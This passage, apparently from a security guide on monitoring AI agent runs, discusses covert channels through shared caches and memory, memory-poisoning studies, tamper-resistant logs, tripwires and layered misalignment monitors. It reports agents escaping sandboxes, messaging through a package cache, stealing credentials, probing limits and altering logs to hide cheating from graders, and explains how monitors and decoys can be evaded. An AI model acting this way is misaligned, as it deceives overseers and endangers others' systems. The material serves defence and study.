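| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The reduction is large partly because the baseline gives every agent every permission, which few companies do. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling alone. The score also rises when the system removes permissions by mistake. Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, solely by removing permissions that two tasks needed.

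Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. The share of tasks in which a model withheld a necessary permission had to be below 10%, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90 across the permission types. No setting of either model met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks at its standard setting and granted unnecessary ones in 42%. The small classifier granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks at the same setting.

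The rules forbidding certain combinations of permissions made no difference while the classifier worked. Noyan then removed the classifier, as an attacker might, and applied the rules to each department's full ceiling. They cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate engineering tasks, 22% of security tasks and 31% of data analysis tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair, but the rules removed one of the two permissions because the department was entitled to both. Applying a rule only when an agent tries to use the second permission would avoid this in principle, but Noyan has not tested it.

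The study has a single author, uses invented data, and includes no tasks from an attacker. The lack of attacks matters because anyone who can change a task's description can influence what the classifier grants. The test set is also small, so the 23% figure could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

If the same rate held at the invented company, about 69 of its 300 daily runs would lack something they needed. The company could instead have the classifier block nothing and log each permission it would have withheld. When a run uses one of those permissions, the log entry gives a reviewer a reason to look at the task. A wrong prediction then takes a few minutes of the reviewer's time instead of causing the run to fail.

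## Monitoring shared storage and services

Because each run has its own token, the invented company can trace every request to the run that made it. But two runs with valid tokens can affect each other through anything both can use. For example, a coding run may install a package that another run brought into the cache, or learn what other runs are doing from a list of folders. The security team therefore has to monitor what passes through shared resources as well as who uses them.

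Agents can start using such a connection without being told to. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated world, reports that agents in some early runs without a sandbox came across other runs in progress and started interacting with them. The researchers then gave each agent its own view of the file system and blocked all network access except to the simulated world.

### How resources carry information and code

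| Resource | What a run can leave there | How it reaches a later run |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | Text, data or programs | The later run opens the file |
| Names and listings | Folder names, labels, sizes and dates | The later run lists the folder, even if it cannot open the files |
| Package cache | A package that the cache did not hold before | The later run installs it and executes its code |
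| Agent memory | A fact, preference or instruction | Software adds it to the later run's prompt |
| Queue (a list of waiting jobs) | A job and its instructions | The next free run takes the job |
| Ticket desk | Replies and attachments | The later run reads the ticket's history |
| Build output | A compiled program | A run or server executes it |

A run has to open a file or list a folder to find what is there, so storage logs can record that it looked. Queues and agent memory deliver their contents automatically, so the receiving run may never make a request. The company therefore needs to record each delivery.

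### Sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing

Sharing is sanctioned if the resource's owner has approved who may write, who may read and what kind of content may pass between them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI laboratory where parallel agents in separate sandboxes share findings and code by design. The laboratory monitors its agents' text channels, but recognises that models might discover unmonitored channels or use messages to get around the restrictions on a single agent.

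The hypothetical company could approve three flows: packages from public sources to the cache, summaries from report-writing runs to coding runs through the bucket, and code from coding runs to the build system. Any other flow between runs is unsanctioned until an owner approves it. An unsanctioned flow is not necessarily malicious, since an agent may have saved a file in the wrong place.

Approved sharing can also disclose too much. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks about the group's work, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal an unpublished project. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which information is safe to share.

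Storing different kinds of information separately can reduce this risk. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares reusable experience between users but keeps it separate from their personal preferences. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a broader rule that writing information to shared storage must never silently increase the number of people or agents who may see it. The invented company can apply this rule by limiting each shared file to the readers of its most restricted source.

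### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to run that program so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except the customer. The customer can see wrong results and complain about them, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three categories:

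- **Storage channels** use anything the system keeps that the confined program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels** use outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services.
- **Covert channels** use effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

An agent's run can have a storage channel, such as a folder name in the package cache; a legitimate channel, such as an approved summary in the bucket; and a covert channel, such as a slowdown that other runs can detect.

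Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed letting a confined program call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. A company running agents must therefore be able to trust the package cache not to pass information between runs. OpenAI's cache did not meet this condition. According to Wijk and colleagues, the cache software does not keep its users' activity separate, and agents noticed what other runs were installing and later began to send messages.

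Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. Where enforcing this takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information a channel carries. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it unreasonably. A security team should therefore deal with storage channels first.

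### The shared resource matrix

In 1983, Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, described a systematic way to search for channels. The method has five steps:

1. List the shared resources and their attributes, such as a file's contents, name and size.
2. List the operations that processes (running programs) can perform.
3. Draw a table with attributes as rows and operations as columns. Write M where an operation can modify an attribute and R where it can reference, or observe, it.
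4. Add indirect references, in which an operation reveals one attribute by way of another.
5. Examine every row that contains both an M and an R.

*Detecting Covert Channels*, from the University of Texas at Austin, includes a matrix with a row for file size. Reading a file references its size, and writing to it modifies its size. If one process can write to a file and another can read it, the file's size may carry information between them.

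Kemmerer gives four conditions for a storage channel. The sending and receiving processes must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. There must also be some way to start the communication and keep its steps in order. The matrix can rule out attributes that fail the first three conditions, but deciding whether the fourth holds takes imagination and knowledge of the system.

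Processes that are already allowed to communicate directly do not need this analysis. The team should treat each agent run as separate unless an owner has approved sharing between runs.

### A matrix for the package cache

Suppose a tester at the invented company starts a run with the normal read-only credential and tries every operation the package cache offers. The cache blocks uploads, but the run can create folders and view a list of packages recently fetched across all runs.

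| Attribute | Download a package | List a folder | Create a folder | View recent fetches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R, M | | | |
| Directory names | M | R | R, M | |
| List of recent fetches | M | | | R |

Downloading a package needs only read permission, but it can modify all three attributes. If the package is not in the cache, the server fetches a copy, creates a folder for it and adds an entry to the list. Creating a folder is marked both R and M because an error message can show that the name already exists.

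Every row contains both letters, so the cache has three possible channels. The sender and receiver do not have to be active at the same time, because packages and folders stay in the cache after a run ends.

The step for indirect references reveals another leak, which can happen without any agent intending it. When a coding run installs a private project's packages, it reads the project's list of required packages and adds them to the list of recent fetches. A support run that views recent fetches can then learn which packages the project uses, even though it has no permission on the code host.

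Kemmerer recommends estimating how much data a channel can carry before choosing whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. If a folder name can hold 200 characters and the server accepts ten new folders a second, folder names can carry 2,000 characters a second, or about a page of text. Limiting each run to 20 new folders an hour would reduce this to 4,000 characters an hour, which is still far more than enough to send a password.

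| Channel | Decision | Change to the cache | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory names | Remove | Only the server may create folders | Names that the server creates during downloads |
| List of recent fetches | Separate by run | Each run sees only its own fetches | Clues from how quickly a package arrives |
| File contents | Log | Record who first requested each package and who downloaded it later | A run's choice of which package to add |

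The company cannot remove the channel through file contents without giving up the cache, which exists to let runs share packages. The list of recent fetches is easier to fix because runs do not need to see one another's entries. Once each run can detect only its own changes to the list, runs can no longer pass information to one another through it.

Agents can still use directory names as a channel after losing permission to create folders. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents requested web pages under made-up names, and the cache stored those names. The hypothetical company's server should store a name only after an approved source confirms that the package exists.

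The team should then repeat the test with two runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) uses a similar approach to test whether one session can affect another or read information not marked as shared.

### Five checks on shared resources

| Check | What should raise an alert | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writes by read-only identities | Any file, name, label or setting that such an identity adds or changes | Changes the server makes in response to a download |
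| Items that pass between unrelated runs | A writer and reader with no common task, project or approved flow | Text that a run copies into a new file |
| Growth in names or listings | More new names than in the busiest normal hour, or an unusual number from one run | Slow growth spread across many runs |
| Packages that differ from their source | A stored file whose fingerprint does not match the publisher's | A package that was already malicious when published |
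| Secrets left after a clean-up | A credential in the resource or any saved copy of it | Encoded or compressed secrets |

**Writes by read-only identities** should never occur, so the team can investigate every one. The check has to cover labels and descriptions as well as files, because OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages through fields that describe cache entries.

**Items that pass between unrelated runs** are harder to judge. Few of the bucket's 16,000 possible writer-reader pairs exchange a file on a given day. If each of the 200 coding runs reads three summaries, the log contains 600 reads. If 95% of those reads are of summaries about the reader's own project, 30 remain for software or staff to examine. They should start with any file that many unrelated runs read within an hour.

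Monitoring **growth** requires a baseline from normal work. Suppose the company's 300 runs each add two new package names a day on average. That is 60 an hour in total over a ten-hour day, with 150 in the busiest normal hour. OpenAI's main message board grew by almost 400 messages an hour at first, so a limit of 150 an hour would have caught it. But 50 runs that each added three names an hour would stay within the limit.

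Reading a random sample of new names can catch this slower activity. If 5% of the names are messages, a sample of 60 has a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

of containing at least one. The calculation assumes that a reviewer can recognise a message.

**Packages that differ from their source** are a risk because one altered package can affect every run that installs it. Software can calculate a fingerprint of each stored file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the publisher's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered some of the programs they had been told to attack and apparently found a way to load the altered versions into the cache. Wijk and colleagues did not see the agents get the cache to deliver an altered version in place of the original. The company should get the fingerprints directly from publishers and keep them where no run can change them.

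**Secrets can remain after a clean-up** in backups, search indexes and the saved starting states of new runs. Before the clean-up, the team can place a harmless marker in the resource, then search every copy for it afterwards. Any copy that still contains the marker may also contain the secrets. Even if the search finds nothing, the team should replace any secret that a run could have read.

### Planted and corrupted memories

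Lampson's rules begin by requiring that a confined program keep no information between calls. Agent memory is designed to keep such information. In memory poisoning, an attacker puts text in a web page, document or tool result for an agent to save and act on later, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory itself.

The checks on files work poorly for agent memory because memory software often rewrites what it saves. It may extract a few facts from a session, summarise them and merge them with older notes. A search for an attacker's original words may then find nothing. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for when agents reuse state that a summary has changed.

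In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or behaviour in conversation in 500 pairs, and an agent's actions in the other 200. They first measured whether a model or its memory software saved the false memory. They then placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents.

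| Stage | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Model saves a false memory about preferences or behaviour | 64–99.8% |
| Model saves a false memory about an agent's actions | 6.5–97% |
| Later session retrieves it, related request | 90–98% |
| Later session retrieves it, unrelated request | 3–18% |
| Agent acts on it after retrieval, related request | 60–89% |

The first two rows cover models that decide for themselves what to save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in both. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack changed agents' actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

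Warnings in a model's instructions helped some models much more than others. One set of optimised warnings reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about preferences and behaviour to 6.2%. After the researchers adapted the attack to those warnings, the rate rose to 64.6%. The same warnings kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against the adapted attack.

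In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text through longer sequences of tasks. They added one malicious instruction to a tool result in the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table gives results for five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, in 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

| Memory system | Sequences that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it affected | Later tasks affected by an optimised instruction |
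|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking example, it kept the exact text but left it out of the facts it gave the agent. Scanning only stored memory would therefore overstate the effect on later work, so the team also needs a record of what each run retrieved.

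The instruction also spread into new entries. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the original, unoptimised instruction received at least one copy made after the first task. Deleting the first bad entry would leave those copies in place.

Most of these tests began with an empty memory, which makes a planted entry unusually easy to retrieve. Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas. The planted instruction then affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, but with Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45% of sequences. If the invented company's coding agents shared a memory and 5% of their runs followed a planted instruction, ten runs a day would follow it.

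An entry's source also matters. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. Text from other agents and from tool results did more damage than text from users. Systems that broke information into facts were more resistant than those that stored it intact, which is consistent with Mem0's low storage rate in Yang and colleagues' tests.

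Some published attacks are less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it. That defence would not help against the single instruction that Yang and colleagues planted.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that generous rules for saving and retrieving memories help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. Stricter rules would reduce exposure but make memory less useful. Disabling memory does not necessarily stop agents from passing on goals. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. When researchers disabled the agents' memory, some passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

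To monitor memory, the company should record five facts with each entry: the run that wrote it, the source of its information, the date, who may read it, and any earlier entries it draws on. The following cases deserve an alert:

- An entry describes a user's preference but comes from a document or tool result.
- An entry tells agents to use a particular address, account or package.
- A run retrieves an entry that belongs to another user or project.
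- A tool writes to memory directly, without going through the memory software.

The company can also prevent one user's stored entries from being retrieved for another. The survey cites experiments with invented users in which a shared memory allowed this. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, or checking each entry's owner afterwards could each prevent it.

After finding a bad entry, the team should delete it and everything that draws on it, then review the runs that retrieved any of that material. It should then check for surviving copies using requests related to the entry. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, unrelated requests retrieved false memories at most 18% of the time, so a general test could easily miss a copy.

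### Separate storage or monitored sharing

A company can give each run its own storage and delete it afterwards, or let runs share storage and monitor what passes between them. It can also combine the two by giving every run the same read-only files and a private space for changes.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage for each run | More storage and downloads | Slowest start | Approved outputs; effects on shared hardware |
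| Shared storage with monitoring | Logs and staff time | Fastest | Anything the checks miss, until someone responds |
| Shared read-only files with private changes | Software to prepare and check the files | Nearly as fast as sharing | Anything harmful in the common files; approved outputs; effects on shared hardware |

Suppose each run at the invented company needs 200 megabytes of packages. Without a shared cache, 300 runs a day would download 60 gigabytes, and each run would wait 20 seconds at 10 megabytes a second. With a cache that holds 90% of the packages and delivers them ten times as fast, each run would wait about four seconds. Going without the cache would add about 80 minutes of waiting a day across all runs. That delay is modest, but every run would also need some access to outside package sources.

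If staff spend five minutes checking each of the bucket's 30 unusual reads a day, monitoring takes them two and a half hours daily. They may still find a harmful file only after other runs have used it.

The combined arrangement resembles Lampson's remedy for a leak through file locks. If another program tries to change a file that a confined program is reading, the system gives the confined program a copy. The system can save space by waiting until such a conflict occurs before making the copy (Portland State University lecture slides, 2007). Similarly, the invented company could publish a checked set of packages each night and keep each run's changes private.

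This would suit the package cache, because runs need its packages but have no reason to message one another there. The storage bucket should stay shared, because coding runs need the summaries that report runs write. The company should monitor the bucket and stop runs from using it for temporary files.

Separate storage does not prevent every leak. *Airlock* (2026) places agents in protected virtual machines, but acknowledges that an agent might still send signals by competing for shared hardware. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, also accepts that some covert channels will remain. Its remedies include sending requests at fixed times, making outputs a standard size and limiting how often agents can act. The remaining channels carry little information, and staff can monitor them. These measures delay ordinary work, so most companies can reserve them for their most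 sensitive data.

### Why no list of channels is complete

Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Kemmerer claimed that the matrix increases confidence in a search, but not that it guarantees finding every channel. A matrix based on a written description can miss what the software actually does, so Kemmerer recommended repeating the analysis on the program's code. A company that buys its package cache may be unable to inspect the cache's code.

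Searching for software faults does not solve the problem either, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. The invented company's cache, for example, delivers packages faster when it already holds them, so a run may be able to tell from the delay whether an earlier run requested a particular package. The cache is working properly, and the matrix above has no row for response time.

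Kemmerer's separate conditions for such timing channels require a clock and a sender that can affect how long the receiver waits. According to the University of Texas at Austin's lecture, however, the matrix does not work for timing channels. Kemmerer assumed that only one process is active at a time, but about 15 of the company's runs overlap at any moment.

Approved outputs also pose a difficulty because a report run can choose among several accurate summaries, and its choice can carry information. The company cannot remove that freedom without limiting the run's ability to write useful reports.

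New software versions can add attributes and operations, so the team should update the matrix after each upgrade. Whenever the team discovers a new channel, it should also update the matrix and check the other shared systems for the same attribute. For example, if response time reveals earlier activity in the package cache, the team should test the storage bucket and the code host for the same effect.

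## Logs, alerts and the decision to stop a run

A search for channels between runs will always miss some, so a security team also needs records of what each run did and people who can stop a run when those records look wrong. Many companies lack the records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both figures are self-reported, and few respondents are likely to have tested their claim by tracing an action from start to finish.

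### Records to collect

| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Token service and sign-in system | Which run received or used which credential |
| Settings changes | Administration tools of each service | New accounts, permissions and network rules |
| Data access | Bucket, database, secrets manager and cache | Which items a run read or wrote |
| Network | Proxy, firewall and name-lookup server | Which addresses a container contacted, and how much it sent |
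| Host | The machine that the container runs on | Programs started and attempts to gain administrator rights |
| Tool calls | The harness | The command that the model requested and the result it received |

After the July incident, OpenAI announced a common baseline of identity, network and settings records for all its research environments, with extra sensors on the host machines. The network records should include name lookups, which turn a web address into a numerical one. In September 2026, a model in training used such lookups to reach the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate.

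Every record should contain the time in UTC, the identity, the action, the resource, the result and the run identifier. The log should also include refused requests, since an agent that is testing its limits will produce many of them.

### Joining the records

Assuming each run makes 2,000 tool calls, the invented company's 300 runs make 600,000 calls in a ten-hour day, or about 17 a second. If the team matches two logs by time alone, and the logs' clocks can differ by up to two seconds in either direction, each record in one log could match any of about 67 calls in the other. Including a run identifier in both logs removes this ambiguity.

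Some systems cannot record the run identifier because they never receive the run's token. The customer database, for example, recognises only its own credential. To find the run behind an action on these systems, the team has to follow a chain of other identifiers. The table shows the chain from a suspicious database query back to the coding run that caused it.

| Log | Entry | Identifier that leads to the next log |
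|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Query at 14:32 from the build system's address | Address and time |
| Build system | Job 4410 running at that address | Job number and code version c9e2 |
| Secrets manager | Job 4410 read the database credential at 14:31 | Confirms the job number |
| Code host | Token 7f31 pushed version c9e2 | Token number |
| Token service | Token 7f31 belongs to run 0817 | Run identifier |

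If the build system discarded its job records after a week, the chain would break at the second row, and the company could no longer tell which run had queried the database. The team can measure this weakness by taking 100 random records from each log and trying to trace each one to a run. Even a 99% success rate would leave 6,000 tool calls a day that can't be traced.

### What cloud providers record by default

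In 2025, the three largest cloud providers automatically logged changes to settings, but they did not log most reads and writes of stored items unless the customer had turned those logs on. Companies often assume that their provider logs everything.

| Provider | Changes to settings | Reads and writes of stored items |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | On; searchable for 90 days | Off; the customer chooses how long to keep them |
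| Google Cloud | On; kept for 400 days | Off for most services; kept for 30 days by default |
| Microsoft Azure | On; kept for 90 days | Off until the customer chooses where to send them |

With these defaults, the invented company would learn that somebody had changed the storage bucket's permissions, but not that a coding run had read a particular summary. The check for files that pass between unrelated runs would have no data.

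Records also arrive late. Entries in Amazon's main audit log typically arrived about five minutes after an action, though Amazon didn't guarantee this, and a separate log of requests to its storage service could take hours. An alert cannot fire until its record arrives, so the team should base its most urgent alerts on the fastest log.

Providers change their default logging settings, and an administrator may have changed them on the company's own account. To find out what the account currently logs, a tester reads a marked file, notes the time, and checks whether a record appears and how long it takes. The tester then looks for the same record shortly before the expected retention period ends, to confirm that nobody has shortened the period.

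### Keeping logs where agents cannot write

An agent that can edit a log can remove evidence of its own actions, even if it did not start with that aim. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. The agents put malicious code into the grader's container, printed text meant to mislead it, and exploited the step that shortens long conversations to save space. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to change the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. It found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

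The log store should have its own account, its own administrators and a setting that prevents anyone from changing or deleting records before a fixed date. Programs that send logs should only be able to add records. Each service should send its records as it creates them, because a container's local files are lost when the container is deleted.

The team should also put the log store on the reach graph and look for paths to it. At the invented company, the build system can read the secrets manager, so storing the log administrator's password there would give coding runs a path to the logs. OpenAI had a similar weakness on 19 July, when agents read the credentials for its monitoring sensors from a secrets manager.

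Even with a protected store, agents write some of the text in the logs. File names, search terms and error messages can contain an agent's words, and a language model that reviews the logs may follow an instruction among them. The reviewing model should have no tools for changing permissions or closing alerts, so that a misleading file name can at worst produce a bad summary.

Missing records should trigger their own alert. If the scheduler lists run 0817 as active but the host has sent no records from the run's container for ten minutes, either the run is idle or its sensor has stopped. Numbering each source's records in order also makes a deletion show up as a gap.

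### The transcript and the independent record

A transcript contains the model's messages, its tool requests, the results and sometimes its written reasoning, which can reveal intentions that no network log would show. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that considered using a leaked token against Hugging Face and reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." A network log would show the same activity as a series of requests with a valid credential.

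A transcript shows what an agent requested, but one command can start a program that does much more. METR's investigators also found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its monitors' logs were intact, although METR and OpenAI may have examined different copies.

The remedy is to compare the transcript with records from systems the agent does not control. Suppose a coding run's transcript contains 12 network commands that should contact two addresses in total. If the proxy recorded four, somebody has to explain the other two. Sometimes the explanation is harmless, such as a package that checks for updates when it starts.

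For sensitive work, OpenAI's monitoring system checks an agent's transcript against network logs and other measurements before deciding whether to alert a person.

Companies that buy access to a model also need IDs from the vendor. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, tells them that after a stop they should preserve the request and response IDs, the tool calls and their own application's records. A company that stores the vendor's request ID beside its own run ID can ask the vendor about one request without sending a whole day's logs.

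### How much to store, and for how long

The volume is modest for a company of this size. With 2,000 calls a run and 1.5 kilobytes a record, the daily total is

300 × 2,000 × 1.5 kB = 0.9 GB

| Runs a day | One day | 90 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9 GB | 81 GB | 360 GB |
| 30,000 | 90 GB | 8.1 TB | 36 TB |

An ordinary laptop disk can hold 360 gigabytes. But the estimate assumes one record per call, and a single command may also leave entries in the host, network and storage logs. The estimate also excludes the full text of results. If each call returned 20 kilobytes on average, keeping that text would add 12 gigabytes a day, or 4.8 terabytes over 400 days. The company can keep full results for, for example, 90 days and a fingerprint of each result for the full 400. Shorter retention also limits how much customer data the log store holds.

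The 2026 incident is a useful test for log retention periods. OpenAI's identity alert came 90 days after agents left the first file in the cache. With 30 days of logs, responders on 19 July could have looked back to 19 June, far enough to see the takeover of 26 June but none of the messages from May. With 90 days, the record of the first file would have been about to expire when the alert fired. Under the same 90-day retention, the 84-day notification in Mitiga's example would leave the recipient six days to save evidence from the date of the breach.

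A retention period of 400 days easily covers these delays and lets the team compare a yearly task with the previous year's. A company that cannot afford this for every record should prioritize identity records and settings changes. They take up little space, and without them the other logs are hard to interpret.

### Four kinds of alert

**Fixed rules** compare each record with a condition written in advance. OpenAI says that on 9 July its package cache issued year-long access tokens to agents that had not logged in. The invented company's tokens last an hour, so it could flag any token that lasts longer than a day. Such a rule takes few resources to run, is easy to explain and is almost never wrong, but it detects only the problems its writer anticipated.

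Detecting departures from normal behaviour requires a baseline. If a build job usually reads three secrets, a run that reads 200 stands out, even though the build system has permission to read them all. Suppose the team sets each limit at the level that only one ordinary run in 1,000 exceeds. At 300 runs a day, each measurement would produce about two false alerts a week, and 20 measurements would produce about 40.

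A baseline can also include the behaviour it is meant to detect. Agents were leaving messages in OpenAI's cache from May, so a baseline drawn from June's traffic would have made using the cache as a message board look normal. Normal behaviour also changes with a new model version, so the team should measure the new version separately for a week or two.

Trends can be more informative than single alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking monitors' flags over the course of training to spot new behaviors, and using the results to decide whether to continue or modify the training. The invented company could count each agent's flags every week. An agent that goes from one flag in 500 runs to one in 50 needs a review, even if every flag looks minor.

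**Sequences across runs** join events that look harmless separately. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents posted a Hugging Face production credential on the message board, and a separate run later used it to retrieve more credentials. The invented company could raise an alert when three things happen in order:

1. A run writes text that looks like a credential to a shared resource.
2. A second run reads it.
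3. The second run contacts a service for which it has no token.

The rule has to retain the first event until the third occurs. Agents used the stolen signing key six days after its theft, so a rule that covered only 24 hours would not have linked the two events.

The sequence of actions within a single long run also matters. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The length of a run is also a warning sign, because OpenAI found that the longer agents worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board.

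**Tripwires** are decoy credentials, files or accounts that no legitimate work touches, so any use of one raises an alert. OpenAI's plan includes them. At the invented company, the team could put a false database password in the secrets manager under a plausible name and set the database to raise an alert on any attempt to use it.

The chance of catching an agent depends on how much it reads. If 1% of the stored secrets are decoys and an agent picks 20 at random, the probability that it picks at least one decoy is

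1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If 5% of the secrets are decoys, the chance that an agent opens at least one rises to 64%. An agent that reads every secret will certainly open one, and OpenAI's agents probably would have when they read 956 secrets on 19 July. An agent that goes straight to the secret it needs will probably avoid all the decoys, so the best place for a decoy is next to something valuable.

Backup programs and the company's own secret scanners will also open decoys, so the team has to exclude those programs by identity. Decoys also become less effective over time. According to OpenAI's post on measuring alignment, models are getting better at spotting synthetic data and obstacles that look like tests, and a new generation may easily recognise as artificial an environment that seemed realistic to the previous one. The team should replace its decoys from time to time and check whether each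 new model can pick them out from a list.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The invented company has 300 × 365 = 109,500 runs a year. Suppose one in 10,000 is bad, meaning it does something the company would want to stop. That is about 11 a year. A rule that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about ten true alerts and 1,095 false ones a year.

If p is the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs that the rule catches and f the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then the probability that an alert is true is

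p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would see about three alerts a day and find a bad run roughly once every five weeks. Reviewing the alerts at 30 minutes each would take over 550 hours a year. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed 100 alerts in a row will probably examine the next one less carefully.

Adding a second rule can help a great deal, depending on how the team combines the two.

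| Arrangement | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 10 | 1,095 | 0.9% |
| Two independent rules, alert if both fire | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| Two independent rules, alert if either fires | 11 | 2,179 | 0.5% |
| Two related rules, alert if both fire | 9 or 10 | 328 | About 3% |

The second row's result holds only if the rules make their mistakes independently. They rarely do, because an ordinary event often sets off both. When a popular package releases a major update, many coding runs download files they have never used before and contact new addresses. A rule about unusual packages and a rule about unusual addresses will then flag the same good runs. The last row assumes that the second rule also flags 30% of the good runs that the first rule flags. This produces 30 times as many false alerts as two independent rules would.

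Rules are more independent when they use different evidence. A sensor on the host machine and a model that reads the transcript are less likely to fail together than two rules that use the same network log. The team can measure the overlap by running both rules on a month of past runs and counting how many each flags alone.

The average of 11 bad runs a year may also be misleading, because bad runs tend to come in groups: one run leaves a message or a credential, and others find it. Suppose all 11 belonged to a single event. If the rule had an independent 90% chance of catching each run, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But if every run used a method the rule doesn't cover, it would miss all 11. The share of events that a rule catches can therefore be much higher or lower than the share of runs it catches.

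### How OpenAI filters its alerts

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power to examine a lot of activity, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal calculations | Flags anything of possible concern, accepting some false alarms |
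| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of tests |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history | Reconstructs events, and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3: automated investigation | Transcript, network logs and other measurements | Decides, for sensitive work, whether to alert a person |

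According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Activity from the company's internal programming agents and its most advanced training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

The invented company cannot inspect the inside of a vendor's model, so it would have to start with fixed rules on its own logs. It could still copy the practice of reviewing a random sample of runs. Reviewing 5% of the runs that raise no alert would mean about 15 a day. The sample would have only a 5% chance of including any given missed run, so it would mainly help estimate how much the rules miss. If 20 of these runs shared the same problem, the chance of sampling at least one would be 64%.

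OpenAI uses a model to review its programming agents and advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises earlier work to save space. A turn can be long, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI is probably counting from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and got past the network controls. Agents had first reached the internet through the rebuilt cache almost two days earlier. Like OpenAI's earlier claim about its monitor, the replay had the benefit of hindsight, and nobody outside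 the company has published a check of it.

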